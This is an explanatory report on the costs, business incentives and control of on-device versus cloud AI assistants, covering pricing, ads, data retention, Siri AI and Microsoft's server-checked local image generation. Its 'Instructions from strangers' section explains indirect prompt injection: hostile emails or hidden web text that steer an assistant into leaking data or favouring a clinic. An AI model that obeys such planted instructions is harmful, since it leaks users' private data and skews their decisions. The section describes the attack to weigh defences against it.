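Data centres can also use hardware that would be impractical in a home. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 · Performance per Dollar* puts the cost of running DeepSeek's R1 model at $0.082 per million tokens on a GB200 rack and $0.59 on H100s, when each user gets 54 tokens a second on either system.

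A laptop the user already owns looks better than this comparison suggests. An M4 Max running the same 15 GB model can produce at most 36 tokens a second. If it draws 171 watts, the figure implied by Saad-Falcon and colleagues' tests, and electricity costs 17 cents per kilowatt-hour, a million tokens cost about 22 cents. That is more than on a data-centre chip running at full capacity, but less than a tenth of the cost when that chip serves one person. Someone who generates 20,000 tokens a day would use the laptop for nine minutes a day and pay about $1.64 a year for the electricity. Few people would choose between local and cloud AI because of a cost that small.

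Buying hardware specifically to run the model changes the cost comparison. If the extra memory adds $200 to the laptop's price and the machine lasts four years, the memory alone costs $6.85 per million tokens, almost all of which pays for hours when the model isn't running.

### Falling prices and the case for local models

The price of using a cloud model of a given quality has also dropped quickly. In *The Price of Progress* (first released in November 2025), Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) calculated what it cost to run complete benchmarks on many models between April 2024 and November 2025. They multiplied prices from archived web pages by the number of tokens each model used. For a given score, the cost fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 a year.

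| Benchmark | Yearly fall in cost at a given score | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science questions | 5.3 times | 2.4 to 11.5 |
| Competition mathematics | 11.7 times | 5.3 to 25.9 |
| Fixing software bugs | 4.7 times | 0.7 to 32.2 |

The last row is based on 13 data points, and its interval includes no fall in cost. All three rows cover only models that offered the best value when they were on sale. Across every model in the data, the cost fell more slowly. Gundlach and colleagues attribute about a factor of 3 a year to better algorithms, and the rest to cheaper hardware and stronger competition.

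As small models improve, phones become good enough for more tasks, but the financial case for running models locally weakens. Once a 4-billion-weight model can do what a 30-billion-weight model did a year earlier, a phone can take over the task, but a cloud company can also host the small model and batch requests from thousands of users on it.

Suppose a household would spend $60 on cloud AI in the first year, and could avoid the expense by buying $200 of extra memory. If the quality it needs stays the same, four years of cloud use would cost:

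| Yearly fall in price | Four-year total |
|---|---|
| None | $240 |
| 1.7 times | $128 |
| 5 times | $75 |
| 10 times | $67 |

The memory pays for itself only if prices hardly change. The 1.7 in the second row is the rate Gundlach and colleagues found for the weakest group of models on the science questions, while the rate for the strongest group was 31. Phone-sized models compete with the weakest group, so the slower rate is the fairer one to use for them.

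Other estimates differ widely. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, estimates from five benchmarks that prices have fallen by a factor of 13 a year since 2023. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, finds that they fell only about 40% a year from January 2025 to July 2026, and not at all in the last six months of that period. Roodman tracks the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance, whereas Zhu's index covers the whole range of models on sale. Zhu could not establish any fall in the price of a completed task, although the data for that were thin. A 40% yearly fall is a factor of about 1.7, so the household would still do better in the cloud.

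The cost of using whichever model is best has risen, by contrast. Gundlach and colleagues found that it rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because the best models are larger and write more reasoning before they answer. They worry that only people and organisations with large budgets will be able to afford them. Local models don't solve this problem, since they can't do the same work, but the rising cost gives companies a strong reason to stop using their best chips for easy questions.

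### Secret weights and monthly fees

A company that puts a model on a phone hands over a copy of it. Encryption can make the weights hard to extract, but the phone has to decrypt them to run the model, and the owner has physical access to the phone. A company that runs the model on a server keeps the only copy and sells access to it.

Keeping a model's weights secret helps a company charge more for it, because anyone can host an open-weight model, which pushes its price towards the cost of running it. Moonshot charges $4 per million output tokens for Kimi K2.6, according to Epoch AI, and GPT-5.5 costs 7.5 times as much. Epoch AI guesses that OpenAI keeps about half of its price as gross margin and that Moonshot earns close to nothing. If so, much of the remaining difference would come from GPT-5.5 being a larger model.

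DeepSeek's accounts show that a company can release a model's weights and still earn a margin on running it. At the list price for R1, one day's tokens would have brought in $562,027, more than six times the cost of the servers. DeepSeek's real revenue was lower because it charged less for another model and earned little from many users.

Subscriptions also suit central inference. ChatGPT's main plans have stayed at $20 and $200 a month. With a flat fee, the company profits from light users and can lose money on heavy ones. Some software engineers at Apple may reportedly use up to $300 of tokens a day, which is more than the $200 plan brings in over a month. The provider therefore needs to be able to limit use, which is easy on its own servers. Anthropic, for example, has cut quotas during peak hours. A company could also charge a monthly fee for a local model, as many do for ordinary software,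 but it would have less control over use.

### Advertising in assistants

Advertising in AI assistants is now an established business. OpenAI launched ads in ChatGPT in early 2026, and its *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reported on 31 August that they were generating revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year. The company says ads help pay for the free version and add to revenue from subscriptions, business products and developers' usage fees. By October the ads had reached 89 countries, and OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) announced a new visual format and more tools for measuring the ads' effect.

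The sum is still small. ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users in August, so the ads earned less than a dollar a year from each of them, while a subscriber at $20 a month pays $240 a year. The ads also may not work especially well yet. MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026) reports that some agencies complained publicly, days before the August announcement, that they were not seeing results.

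How OpenAI chooses an ad matters more when the data is intimate. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) reports that software turns the context of the conversation into search queries and embeddings to find ads that might fit. A language model trained for the purpose also interprets the chat and suggests candidate ads. According to Osmundson's *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (2026), this model can follow what someone wants across several messages, and the system then runs an auction among advertisers.

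OpenAI keeps its ad system separate from the system that writes the answers. This should stop a failure in the ad system from delaying a reply, and it makes replies harder for advertisers to influence. But it doesn't keep conversations from the ad system. When OpenAI announced its ad plans, it ruled out ads near sensitive topics such as health, but software has to analyse a chat to detect that it is about a possible pregnancy.

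Ads don't strictly require central inference. A phone could download a few thousand ads and choose among them locally, without revealing why it picked one. But advertisers also want to know whether the ad led to a sale, and a company can answer that much more easily if it has the conversation, the click and the purchase record on its own servers.

### Learning from what people ask

Developers can find where their models fail from logs of real use. OpenAI can train on conversations in its consumer app unless the user turns this off, but by default it does not train on business customers' data. Google improves its keyboard through federated learning, which lets it learn from use without running the model centrally, but this method is slower and has so far produced only small models.

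Companies tend to keep such data partly because it is what economists call non-rival, meaning that using it doesn't use it up. The same chat can train a model, help choose an ad and reveal demand for a new feature. Once a company has paid to collect the data, each further use costs little, so keeping a record can be worthwhile even before the company knows how it will use it.

Data about one person also reveals things about others. If a company already has the messages of a pregnant woman's sister, it may be able to infer the pregnancy without the woman's own data. Her data is then worth less to the company, so the company has little reason to offer her better terms, and refusing to share her data protects her less. These results come from economic models, which assume that companies are more calculating than they often are.

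Additional data also becomes less valuable as a company collects more. A developer learns almost nothing new from the ten-thousandth complaint that an assistant misread a date. Usage data probably gives the largest companies a big advantage in rare situations, such as an unusual illness or a language with few speakers, and a much smaller one in everyday situations.

### Lock-in through stored history

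After two years, the woman's assistant might know her normal pulse, which clinic she prefers and how she writes to her sister. A rival would start with none of this. If she would pay $100 to avoid teaching a new assistant, a rival's service has to be worth at least $100 more to her before she switches. Her current provider can therefore raise its price, show more ads or let quality slip by up to about that much without losing her.

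That is standard switching-cost theory, and it is plausible here. Companies have built assistants that remember earlier sessions, but there is little public evidence on how many users stay because of those memories. A user who mostly asks unconnected questions loses little by leaving.

Running the model on the device doesn't remove this lock-in. If the phone stores the history in a form that only its maker's assistant can use, switching assistants may mean buying a different phone. Storing the history in ordinary files that another model can read helps. In the EU, the GDPR gives people the right to transfer data they gave one service to another. Regulators' guidance excludes what a company inferred from that data, so a user could take her pulse readings but not necessarily the assistant's conclusion about her normal range.

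### Why companies move work onto devices

A company with many users saves money when their devices handle requests that would otherwise go to its servers. Suppose each of the 140 million devices with Gemini Nano handled 20 such requests a day, of 1,000 tokens each. At DeepSeek's average cost, Google would save about $115 million a year. If each request used 25,000 tokens, as a summary of many messages might, it would save about $2.9 billion. Google could probably host a phone-sized model for less than DeepSeek's cost, so both figures are likely too high. The larger saving is also harder to achieve because phones perform worst on long contexts.

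The user bears part of this cost, because 20 queries a day could use about a seventh of a phone's battery.

Developers of small apps benefit too. Apple charges them nothing to use its on-device model, so the maker of a diary app can add a summary feature without a bill that grows with the number of users.

Chips are also scarce. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to produce them grew 3.4 times. The demand figure is rough, because nobody publishes what size of model people are using. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li 2026), a November report for Epoch AI, rates chips by their memory and communication speed as well as their arithmetic. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* reports that, on this measure, capacity for agents' work grew 4.6 times in a year, against 2.6 times for arithmetic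 alone. That is faster than the May estimate but still well short of the tenfold growth in demand. Central inference and training are also expensive. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI expects a shortage to raise the price of the largest models and move everyday users to smaller ones, which would make phones more useful.

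Local models can also respond faster on short tasks. A phone has no queue and needs no network, so it can start at once, while a busy server may take seconds to produce its first token. The quick start suits dictation, word suggestions and live captions. For a long answer, the server usually catches up because it generates tokens faster.

Privacy may help sell devices, and Apple advertises it as a selling point. The effect on sales is hard to measure because there is no otherwise identical iPhone sold without the privacy promise.

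### Apple, Google, Meta and OpenAI

These incentives affect companies differently, depending on what they sell.

| Company | Main source of revenue | Reasons to run models centrally | Reasons to run models on devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | iPhones, about half in its 2025 financial year, then services | Its most capable model doesn't fit on a phone | New AI features help sell new phones, and fewer requests need servers |
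| Google | Advertising, nearly three quarters of its parent company's revenue in 2025 | Search and ads depend on what people ask, and it already owns huge data centres | Lower server costs, and better features for Android phones |
| Meta | Advertising, almost all of it | Conversations can inform ads and recommendations | WhatsApp users expect privacy, and glasses need quick responses |
| OpenAI | Subscriptions, business customers and developers, with ads growing | It sells access to models whose weights it keeps secret | Lower costs for free users, but it doesn't control a major phone system |

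Apple earns most of its money from hardware, so it has the least to gain from reading users' requests. It still runs hard requests on servers, including Google's, and reportedly pays Google for help with its models. Apple also sells advertising and subscriptions, so its incentives are more mixed than its marketing suggests.

Google has strong reasons to run models both on devices and centrally, and it does both, with Gemini Nano on phones and much larger Gemini models in its data centres. A company's revenue is a useful guide to what it will be tempted to do, but doesn't determine what it builds. Meta is the clearest case of a company one would expect to read everything, given its revenue, yet it built Private Processing for WhatsApp, probably because reading people's messages would have damaged a product with billions of users.

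### Memory prices in 2026

AI data centres have made local AI more expensive by buying up memory. *Could AI Memory Demand Wipe Out Budget Phones?* (Lilly, 2026) reports that manufacturers are giving data centres priority over consumer products, and that budget phones may get lower specifications next year. By August, memory cost phone makers more than the main processor (Wang, 2026, *Memory costs overtake smartphone chip costs*). Counterpoint Research, a market analysis firm, then expected shipments of phone processors to fall 14% over the year, and by more than 30% for entry-level phones. In November, *Memory price surge hits smartphones, cutting 2026 mobile SoC shipments nearly 20%* (Wang, 2026) put the total fall at close to a fifth and reported forecasts that memory prices would keep rising through 2027.

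Cheap phones suffer most because memory makes up so much of their cost. In the first quarter of 2026, it accounted for 59% of component costs in phones under $400, according to research by the firm Omdia reported in *Thanks, AI companies* (Rao, 2026). The share was as high as 64% in the lowest tiers, and sales of budget phones are likely to fall 22%, according to *Budget smartphone market collapses under the weight of memory shortages* (Killian, 2026). Omdia expected sales of phones above $400 to grow 5.7%.

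None of these reports identifies an on-device model that a company shrank or cancelled because of memory prices. Apple and Google both released more capable on-device models for their newest phones in 2026. Memory prices probably do affect on-device models in cheaper phones, but indirectly. Cutting a phone from 8 GB to 6 GB removes more memory than the weights of a 3-billion-weight model take up at 4 bits. The woman in the example can plan her week without a server if she owns a recent expensive phone. Makers of $250 phones have less reason than a year ago to include enough memory for this, so if she owns one, her messages will more often go to a data centre.

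## Who decides what the model does

The company behind the assistant decides most of what happens to the woman's messages, whether her phone processes them itself or sends them to a data centre.

Control over what a model does consists of several separate powers. When an assistant tells a user that she may be pregnant and offers to book a doctor, someone has already chosen the model, and someone has trained it and written the standing instructions that let it comment on a raised pulse. Someone has also given it access to her messages, and a program has judged whether the request needed a server. She or the software then approves the booking. Afterwards, someone may inspect the record of what happened, and someone can switch the assistant off or move to another one.

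The table shows who holds each power in five arrangements. The entries for the phone maker's model and the protected cloud are based on Apple's published documents.

| Power | Phone maker's closed model on a phone | Open-weight model on the user's computer | Protected cloud | Ordinary cloud | Local agent that calls a cloud model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the model | Phone's maker | User | Operator | Company, which may offer a menu | User, among those the agent supports |
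| Changing its weights or instructions | Phone's maker, through updates | User | Operator, with new software in a public log | Company, at any time | Provider for the weights, agent's maker and user for the instructions |
| Granting access to data | User, starting from the maker's defaults | User | User, though the operator's software picks what to send | User, by typing, uploading or linking accounts | User, by opening files and accounts to the agent |
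| Approving actions | User, where the maker's design asks | User, under rules she can rewrite | User, where the operator's design asks | User, where the company's design asks | User, where the agent's design asks |
| Deciding when a request goes to the cloud | Maker's software | User, who need never connect one | Operator's software | Every request goes | The agent, at each call to the model |
| Inspecting records | User, for the history on the phone | User | User, after switching on a log of requests sent | Company, with the user seeing her chat history | User for the laptop's files, provider for the requests |
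| Switching it off or leaving | User, often feature by feature | User | User, by giving up the features that need it | User or company | User, who can also change provider |

A phone maker's model and a downloaded open-weight model both run on the user's device. The phone maker chooses its model, changes it and decides when a request goes to the cloud, while the user makes those decisions for an open-weight model. The phone maker has nearly the same powers over its on-device model as over its protected cloud, although the two run in different places.

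The open-weight column somewhat overstates the user's control. She can rewrite the model's instructions in a text file, but changing its trained behavior means retraining it, and few people have the skill or the computer memory for that. She also can't read the weights to find out what the developer trained the model to favor. However, her copy stays the same until she changes it.

In all five arrangements, requiring the user's approval gives the user less control than it seems to, because the user can only accept or refuse what the assistant proposes. If the assistant offers one clinic, whoever designed the search has already ruled out the others.

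### Apple's Siri AI

Siri AI, which Apple released as a beta with iOS 27 in September, is an example of how these powers are divided. According to Apple (2026), it can search a user's messages, emails and photos, answer questions about what is on the screen and take actions inside apps. When it drafts a message, it can imitate the tone and punctuation the user normally uses with the recipient.

Software called the System Orchestrator coordinates the work. It draws on the Spotlight index, a searchable catalogue of what is on the device, and on the App Toolbox, which carries out actions in apps. Apple says that both work entirely on the device. The model that uses their results may run on the device or on Apple's protected servers. Sullivan recounts an Apple demonstration in which the user never opened an app. Siri fetched the World Cup schedule from the web, found a mention of coconut cookies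 in the user's messages, drafted a party invitation with the recipe, and prepared to send it to a group chat.

**Access to data.** Siri can search the content of another company's app only if the developer has connected it to Spotlight. The user then has a say through two switches for each app, according to Apple's *Siri, Dictation & Privacy*, which is dated February 2026 and predates iOS 27. One switch lets Siri carry out requests in the app, and the other lets the app contribute information that personalises Siri. Turning off one leaves the other on.

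The second switch, "Learn from this App", is on by default. In the iOS 18 era, heise online's *Siri learns from apps* reported that activating Siri or Apple Intelligence, Apple's name for its AI features, turned the switch on for every installed app. iOS 27 keeps that default for people who use Siri AI. Someone with 80 apps who wants to allow only five must find and turn off 75 switches. Siri can also search messages from the woman's sister, who has no switch of her own.

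Apple's software chooses what to give the model from the apps that the user allows. She can let Siri learn from her messages, but she doesn't choose which two weeks of them it uses.

Apple also decides which jobs leave the phone. Its privacy terms of September 2026 give an example of each kind: an on-device model ranks notifications, while a description typed into Image Playground, Apple's picture generator, goes to a server. Apple extended its protected system to Google's data centres to handle the most demanding jobs, including those in which the model uses tools. Some features request permission before sending data, such as the shape generator in Apple's office apps, which uses Google Cloud, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple adds new popup for AI features*.

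A user who refuses presumably goes without the feature. Many people with intimate data would rather keep the request on the phone and accept a worse answer. Apple offers organisations a similar option. According to an Apple support page, administrators of managed devices, such as an employer's IT department, can require dictation and translation to stay on the device and can block outside AI services in Siri. Apple's list of AI features that Mac users can turn off doesn't include an option to keep Siri AI's requests on the machine.

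**Choosing another model.** Users can pass a conversation to ChatGPT with a control in the Siri app, according to Mendes (2026) in *Siri AI app lets users easily switch between Siri and ChatGPT*. In May, Bloomberg Law's *Apple to Let Users Choose Rival AI Models Across iOS 27 Features* (2026) reported that Apple planned to let users choose from more models for generating text and images. MacRumors' *Apple's Siri AI Can Be Swapped Out for Claude, ChatGPT, Code Shows* (2026) then described hidden code in iOS 27 that would let Claude appear in Siri in the same way as ChatGPT. The code shows that Apple's engineers prepared for this, though Apple could still leave the feature switched off. Apple says it held Siri AI back from iPhones in the EU because of rules about supporting other assistants.

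Choosing ChatGPT in Siri also means that OpenAI's servers process the conversation under OpenAI's terms, so the user gives up Apple's protected cloud. Siri can't use a protected server running a model of the user's choice, because the phone uses attestation to reject any protected server whose software Apple hasn't approved. The same check stops Google, which owns some of the machines, from altering what runs on them.

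A user can turn on a report of the requests her phone sends to Apple's servers or to an outside model, and export it as a file. The report covers only requests that leave the device, so she can't use it to find out which messages the on-device model read before it mentioned pregnancy. Siri conversations are easier to find. The Siri app keeps them indefinitely unless she changes a setting, and copies them to her other devices, as Tom's Guide's *The new Siri app in iOS 27 is keeping receipts* explains. She can inspect these conversations, and so can anyone who knows her passcode.

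Apple used to provide one switch for all of Apple Intelligence. Dormann (2026), a software security analyst, reported the day after iOS 27 came out that the switch was gone and that upgrading had turned the features back on for people who had turned them off. Some controls remain, but he found the one for writing assistance under Screen Time, among the parental restrictions, which are off by default. He also couldn't tell whether Siri Classic, the older assistant, used more AI with its standard settings than Siri AI did with everything disallowed.

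Leaving Siri AI doesn't remove AI from the phone. According to Apple's *iPhone User Guide*, people who don't use it still have the earlier Writing Tools and Visual Intelligence. A user who goes back to Siri Classic to avoid the new system could also leave more of her words with Apple, if the February terms still cover Siri Classic. Those terms let Apple keep transcripts of Siri requests for up to two years, under a random identifier that changes several times an hour, and review some of them. Apple's protected servers keep nothing after replying.

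*Mandatory Apple Intelligence* (Tsai, 2026) collects developers' arguments about whether Apple Intelligence should have a general off switch. John Gruber, a writer who follows Apple closely, compared such a switch to one for Spotlight, implying that AI is now part of the system. Tsai, who develops Mac software, replied that people can turn off Spotlight and that this is good. Gruber later pointed out that some institutions have rules against AI and won't install the new Mac system until they can remove the AI.

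By October a programmer, Om Lahore, had published a tool for switching the system off on a Mac. It applies the restrictions Apple provides, deletes the models, and redirects later downloads so that they fail and the models don't return. Mac users can therefore regain this control if they are willing to run a stranger's program.

### Local pictures and remote rules

Apple's phone at least runs its on-device features without asking a server for permission each time. Microsoft's Paint and Photos programs for Windows do ask. On computers with an AI chip they can generate pictures locally, and Xusheng Li took the programs apart to see how. According to *Models on Device, Governance in the Cloud*, a summary of that work, each picture takes five steps:

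1. The computer sends the user's description and settings to Microsoft, whose servers check them against its rules.
2. If the description passes, the servers return a revised version of it with two one-time numbers.
3. The chip in the computer makes the picture.
4. A separate program hides one of the numbers in the picture by slightly changing its pixels. In Li's tests it changed more than 70% of them.
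5. When the user saves the picture, the computer uploads it, and Microsoft returns a signed record that AI made it.

If the woman used Paint to make a card announcing a pregnancy, her laptop would generate the image, but Microsoft would receive her description beforehand and the finished card afterwards. Microsoft can also turn the feature off, since it requires an internet connection and a signed-in account.

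Microsoft's support pages confirm part of Li's account. They mention the account, the connection, the filtering on its servers, and the collection of device and user identifiers to prevent abuse, but not the hidden number or how long Microsoft keeps its logs. The number contains no name. Microsoft could match it to an account if it stored both, but whether it does is unknown. Li could observe traffic between the computer and the servers but not Microsoft's databases, so press reports that the mark identifies individual people went further than the evidence. Microsoft had made no public statement by the end of August.

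*Models on Device, Governance in the Cloud* also claims that none of six large vendors leaves its rules on the device, but its comparison doesn't fully support this. OpenAI, Google and Adobe generate the pictures in the comparison in their own data centres, so their rules would naturally be there too. Meta's arrangement depends on the product. Apple adds a hidden watermark to photos edited with AI, which users can't turn off, but the phone seems to do this without a server issuing a number for each picture. Only Microsoft clearly combines a local model with rules enforced from its servers on every request.

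The article gives four reasons for this design, some stronger than others. One is that filters need frequent updates, but antivirus programs already download new rules every few hours and apply them locally. Another is that a signature is useful only if a trusted company holds the signing key. That is true, but Microsoft could sign a hash computed on the user's machine without receiving the picture. Tracing abuse is a better reason, because it needs a central record.

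The last reason is Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act, which requires AI companies to mark generated content so that software can detect it. A single mark shared by every picture would meet this requirement, so giving each picture a different number was Microsoft's own choice.

### Instructions from strangers

People other than the user and vendor can also direct an assistant. A language model receives the user's request, the standing instructions and the text of an email as a single stream of tokens. Ordinary software can keep commands and data separate, but a language model has only a learned tendency to follow some parts of the stream and treat the rest as material to read. A stranger's text can therefore work as a command. Researchers call this indirect prompt injection.

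Sullivan cites the programmer Simon Willison's term "lethal trifecta" for the dangerous combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out. Siri's World Cup demonstration used all three. An assistant with only two of these is much safer. For example, one that reads private messages and hostile web pages but can't send anything can't leak the private data.

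Protecting the computation doesn't stop hostile content from influencing the model. A protected server that receives a hostile email still runs exactly the software it attested to, and a model on a phone processes the same text. Where the model runs matters only indirectly, through its effect on the model's quality and permissions.

Attackers can also try again. In Meta's test, hidden instructions succeeded against its laptop model, Muse Glimmer, 28.4% of the time. If each attempt were independent, the chance that at least one of five would work is

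1 − (1 − 0.284)⁵ ≈ 0.81

A model that resists one trick will probably resist similar ones, so real attempts aren't independent and the true figure should be lower. But sending another email takes almost no effort, so a defence that works only most of the time is a poor one.

Better defences remove one part of the combination. The assistant can ask the user for approval before it sends anything. But people who see such requests all day stop reading them, and a request written by a deceived model may mislead even a careful reader. Web searches also send information out, and few assistants ask before searching.

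Radovič and colleagues designed a system in which a small local model reads each message and can return only an answer in a fixed form. They built it for privacy, but it also offers a stronger barrier against hostile messages. Such a message could make the small model give the wrong answer, but could hardly make it forward an inbox. The system completed fewer tasks, however.

Hostile text can be used to influence an assistant's recommendations as well as to steal data. A clinic could add hidden text to its website telling assistants that it is the best choice for early pregnancy. If this shifts the assistant's ranking even slightly, the clinic has taken over part of a decision that the table lists as belonging to the user and the vendor, and neither is likely to notice.

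### Duties of loyalty

Some proposals would leave these powers with companies but restrict how they use them. In 2016 the American law professor Jack Balkin proposed treating companies that hold people's data as "information fiduciaries". A fiduciary, such as a trustee or a lawyer, is legally required to put another person's interests first. Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog, also law professors, later argued for a duty of loyalty that would bar companies from designing tools, or using data, against the interests of the people who trust them.

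Suppose a woman's AI assistant can book her at a clinic ten minutes from home with an opening on Tuesday, or at one forty minutes away that pays the assistant's maker $30 for each booking. Under a law based on disclosure, the company can send her to the second clinic if the assistant's terms mention referral fees. A duty of loyalty would forbid that however clearly the terms disclosed the fees, whether the model ran on her phone or in a data centre.

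Lina Khan and David Pozen published the best-known criticism in 2019. They argued that a company's directors already owe duties to its shareholders, and that a company that relies on advertising can't also put its users first. They also worried that calling such companies fiduciaries would make them look trustworthy and weaken the case for stronger measures, such as limits on their size or business model. Supporters can reply that the law often limits how a company may earn money for its shareholders. That answers the point about directors, but a company whose main revenue depends on influencing its users would still have to change its business or keep breaking the duty.

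Loyalty is also harder to define than the clinic example suggests. The assistant has guessed that she may be pregnant, but she asked only for help with her week. Some people would want to be told, while others would be horrified to see the guess on a lock screen. A rule against referral fees doesn't settle whether to tell her, and a company required to act in her "best interests" might decide that it knows them better than she does. Her interests can also conflict with other people's. For example, an assistant that was perfectly loyal to a jealous husband would search the family's shared photos for him.

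Someone also has to detect the breach. Suppose a loyal assistant would split bookings evenly between two clinics, and a disloyal one sends 60% to the clinic that pays. The woman can't detect this from one booking, and an investigator would need about 200 bookings to detect it reliably. If the models run on phones or protected servers, no company holds those bookings in one place, so a regulator would have to test the assistant with invented patients.

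### Agents that belong to the user

The other approach is to give these powers to the user through a user-owned agent, whose model, instructions and memory she controls on her own computer or a rented server. Nobody else could then change overnight which clinic it chooses. Radovič and colleagues' results suggest that this is already practical for everyday tasks on a good laptop with Qwen3.6 27B. But the same model disclosed personal details more often than the other two that Meta compared, so an agent that only its owner controls can still reveal her private information.

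Data portability would make leaving easier for people who don't want to run anything themselves. To move her assistant, the woman would need more than the GDPR's existing portability right gives her, including the assistant's memory, her instructions to it and the list of permissions she has granted. Tim Berners-Lee, who invented the web, has promoted a more ambitious version called Solid, in which people keep their data in their own stores and apps request access. But if exporting is easy, a partner who knows the passcode could take the entire archive in a minute, including years of the sister's messages.

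Most people may never use any of these powers. Google paid Apple about $20 billion in 2022 to be the default search engine in Safari, according to documents from the US antitrust case against Google, even though users can change the setting in a few taps. Google would have kept many of those users without paying, so it evidently thought the others were worth the money. If people treat assistants the same way, the right to choose a model will matter mainly to a minority, and whoever sets the default will choose for everyone else.

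That makes it more important to regulate defaults, but choice still has some value, because a minority that can leave puts some pressure on a company, as the institutions refusing Apple's new Mac system do. Dormann's report points to a modest rule that would help even people who rarely open their settings: an update shouldn't reverse a choice the user has already made.

A more serious objection to user control is that some users are careless. A vendor that controls the model can block known scams and fix a flaw on millions of phones overnight, while a user who runs her own agent may give it access to her bank account, ignore updates for a year and turn off all confirmation prompts because they annoy her. Her mistakes also put the people who write to her at risk. Fraudsters would take advantage too, by phoning people and talking them through the settings, as they already do with bank transfers.

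Letting users choose which model reads their calendar, or keep requests on the phone, carries little risk of fraud, but letting them remove the confirmation before the assistant sends money or messages carries a lot. A phone maker could give users the first two controls and put a day's delay on the third. The delay would barely inconvenience someone who wants the change, and it would disrupt a fraud that relies on rushing the victim.

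## What providers, courts and regulators can see

To catch fraud or misuse, a company needs to see some of what people do with its model. Once it keeps records for that purpose, its reviewers can read them, courts can demand them and intruders can steal them, even though most of the people in those records have done nothing wrong.

### How long providers keep conversations

The terms at OpenAI and Anthropic depend more on the type of account than on how intimate the conversation is.

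| Account | How long the provider keeps conversations | Training on them |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, personal | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | Yes, unless the user turns it off |
| OpenAI's service for developers | Up to 30 days by default, to look for abuse | Only if the customer opts in |
| OpenAI with Zero Data Retention | No copy after the reply, except images flagged as possible child abuse | Only if the customer opts in |
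| Claude, personal | 30 days, or up to five years if the user allows training | The user chooses |
| Claude's most capable models, business | 30 days, with exceptions for eligible customers | Only with the customer's permission |

The 30-day retention rule for developers comes from OpenAI's documentation, as quoted in Physea Labs' *How long do vendors keep your data* (2026). According to Proqtor's summary of Anthropic's consumer terms, if a woman pastes her sister's messages into a personal Claude account and has allowed training, Anthropic can keep a copy for five years. A hospital that sends the same text through OpenAI's Zero Data Retention service leaves no copy with OpenAI.

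Businesses have disputed these terms this year. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic began keeping prompts and replies from its most capable models for 30 days, even for companies that previously had zero retention. By default no employee can read them, according to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. A small group of approved reviewers can open a conversation in some cases, such as when automated systems flag it, and a tamper-proof log records each access.

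In *While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy*, Forlini (2026) quotes an adviser who described an "almost allergic reaction" to Anthropic's data retention requirement among companies, many of which feared for their trade secrets. Willing (2026) reports in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* that Microsoft restricted its own staff's use of the models. In August OpenAI publicly repeated its offer of zero retention. Anthropic gave way in September and let eligible customers use Mythos and Fable without retention while it finished EFS, its scheme for keeping the records in customers' own cloud accounts. On 23 November Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* that businesses could now keep prompts and replies on their own servers.

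Neither the June rule nor the September retreat changed the terms for consumers, because Anthropic already stored their conversations. Even for businesses with "zero retention," the provider may keep metadata, usage reports and safety signals, and Willing advises buyers to ask about each.

### Courts and human reviewers

A court can override a company's deletion schedule. In May 2025, in The New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted. For months, chats that users had deleted stayed on OpenAI's servers as possible evidence. Willison (2025), in *OpenAI no longer has to preserve all of its ChatGPT data*, reports that a new order on 9 October ended this duty except for accounts that the newspaper had flagged, and that the chats already saved stayed accessible. In January 2026 a district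 judge upheld an order for OpenAI to hand over 20 million chats with identifying details removed.

Willison noted at the time that the preservation order didn't affect customers with Zero Data Retention, because OpenAI had stored none of their data. In response to the order, OpenAI's Sam Altman proposed an "AI privilege", under which conversations with an AI would be treated like conversations with a lawyer or doctor. Courts have shown little sign of creating one. In February 2026 a federal judge in New York ruled that a defendant's exchanges with Claude about his own case weren't privileged.

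Companies also pay people to review samples of real use, usually to judge how well the model performed. In early 2026 the Swedish newspapers Svenska Dagbladet and Göteborgs-Posten reported that contractors in Nairobi were reviewing footage from Meta's AI glasses, including clips of people undressing and using the toilet. Meta's terms allow human review of what people share with its AI. The wearers had accepted those terms, but other people in the footage had not.

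Similar reports about ChatGPT followed in September. Constantin's *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (2026) also cites a 2025 ruling by the EU's top court that the company collecting the data must tell users. OpenAI anonymises the chats first but acknowledges that some sensitive information may remain visible, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* (2026). Removing names would do little to hide the identity of a deputy head who crews a lifeboat, because few people fit that description. Two users have since filed a proposed class action claiming that OpenAI misled them about how private their chats were, as Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reports. No court has ruled on that claim.

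### Two million planted secrets

Outsiders can rarely check a company's promises about storage. HD Moore, chief research officer at the security company Dragos, found a way to test some of them. Between July and November 2026, his team sent about two million prompts to widely used AI services. Each prompt contained a unique web link and a unique set of working keys to an empty Amazon cloud account. If anyone used the link or the keys, the team could tell which prompt that person had read and which privacy setting it was sent under.

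Moore (2026), in *Three breaches, endless leaks*, reports that attackers had broken into three companies that host models, none of which knew until Dragos told them. KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* reports that in the largest breach, the attackers took every request that Dragos sent during a few short periods in late October, and tried some of the keys in them within hours. The stolen requests included some that the host had rejected before any model ran, so the attackers were probably copying traffic as it arrived. As Moore notes, a setting that tells the host not to store a prompt doesn't help when the attacker is already inside.

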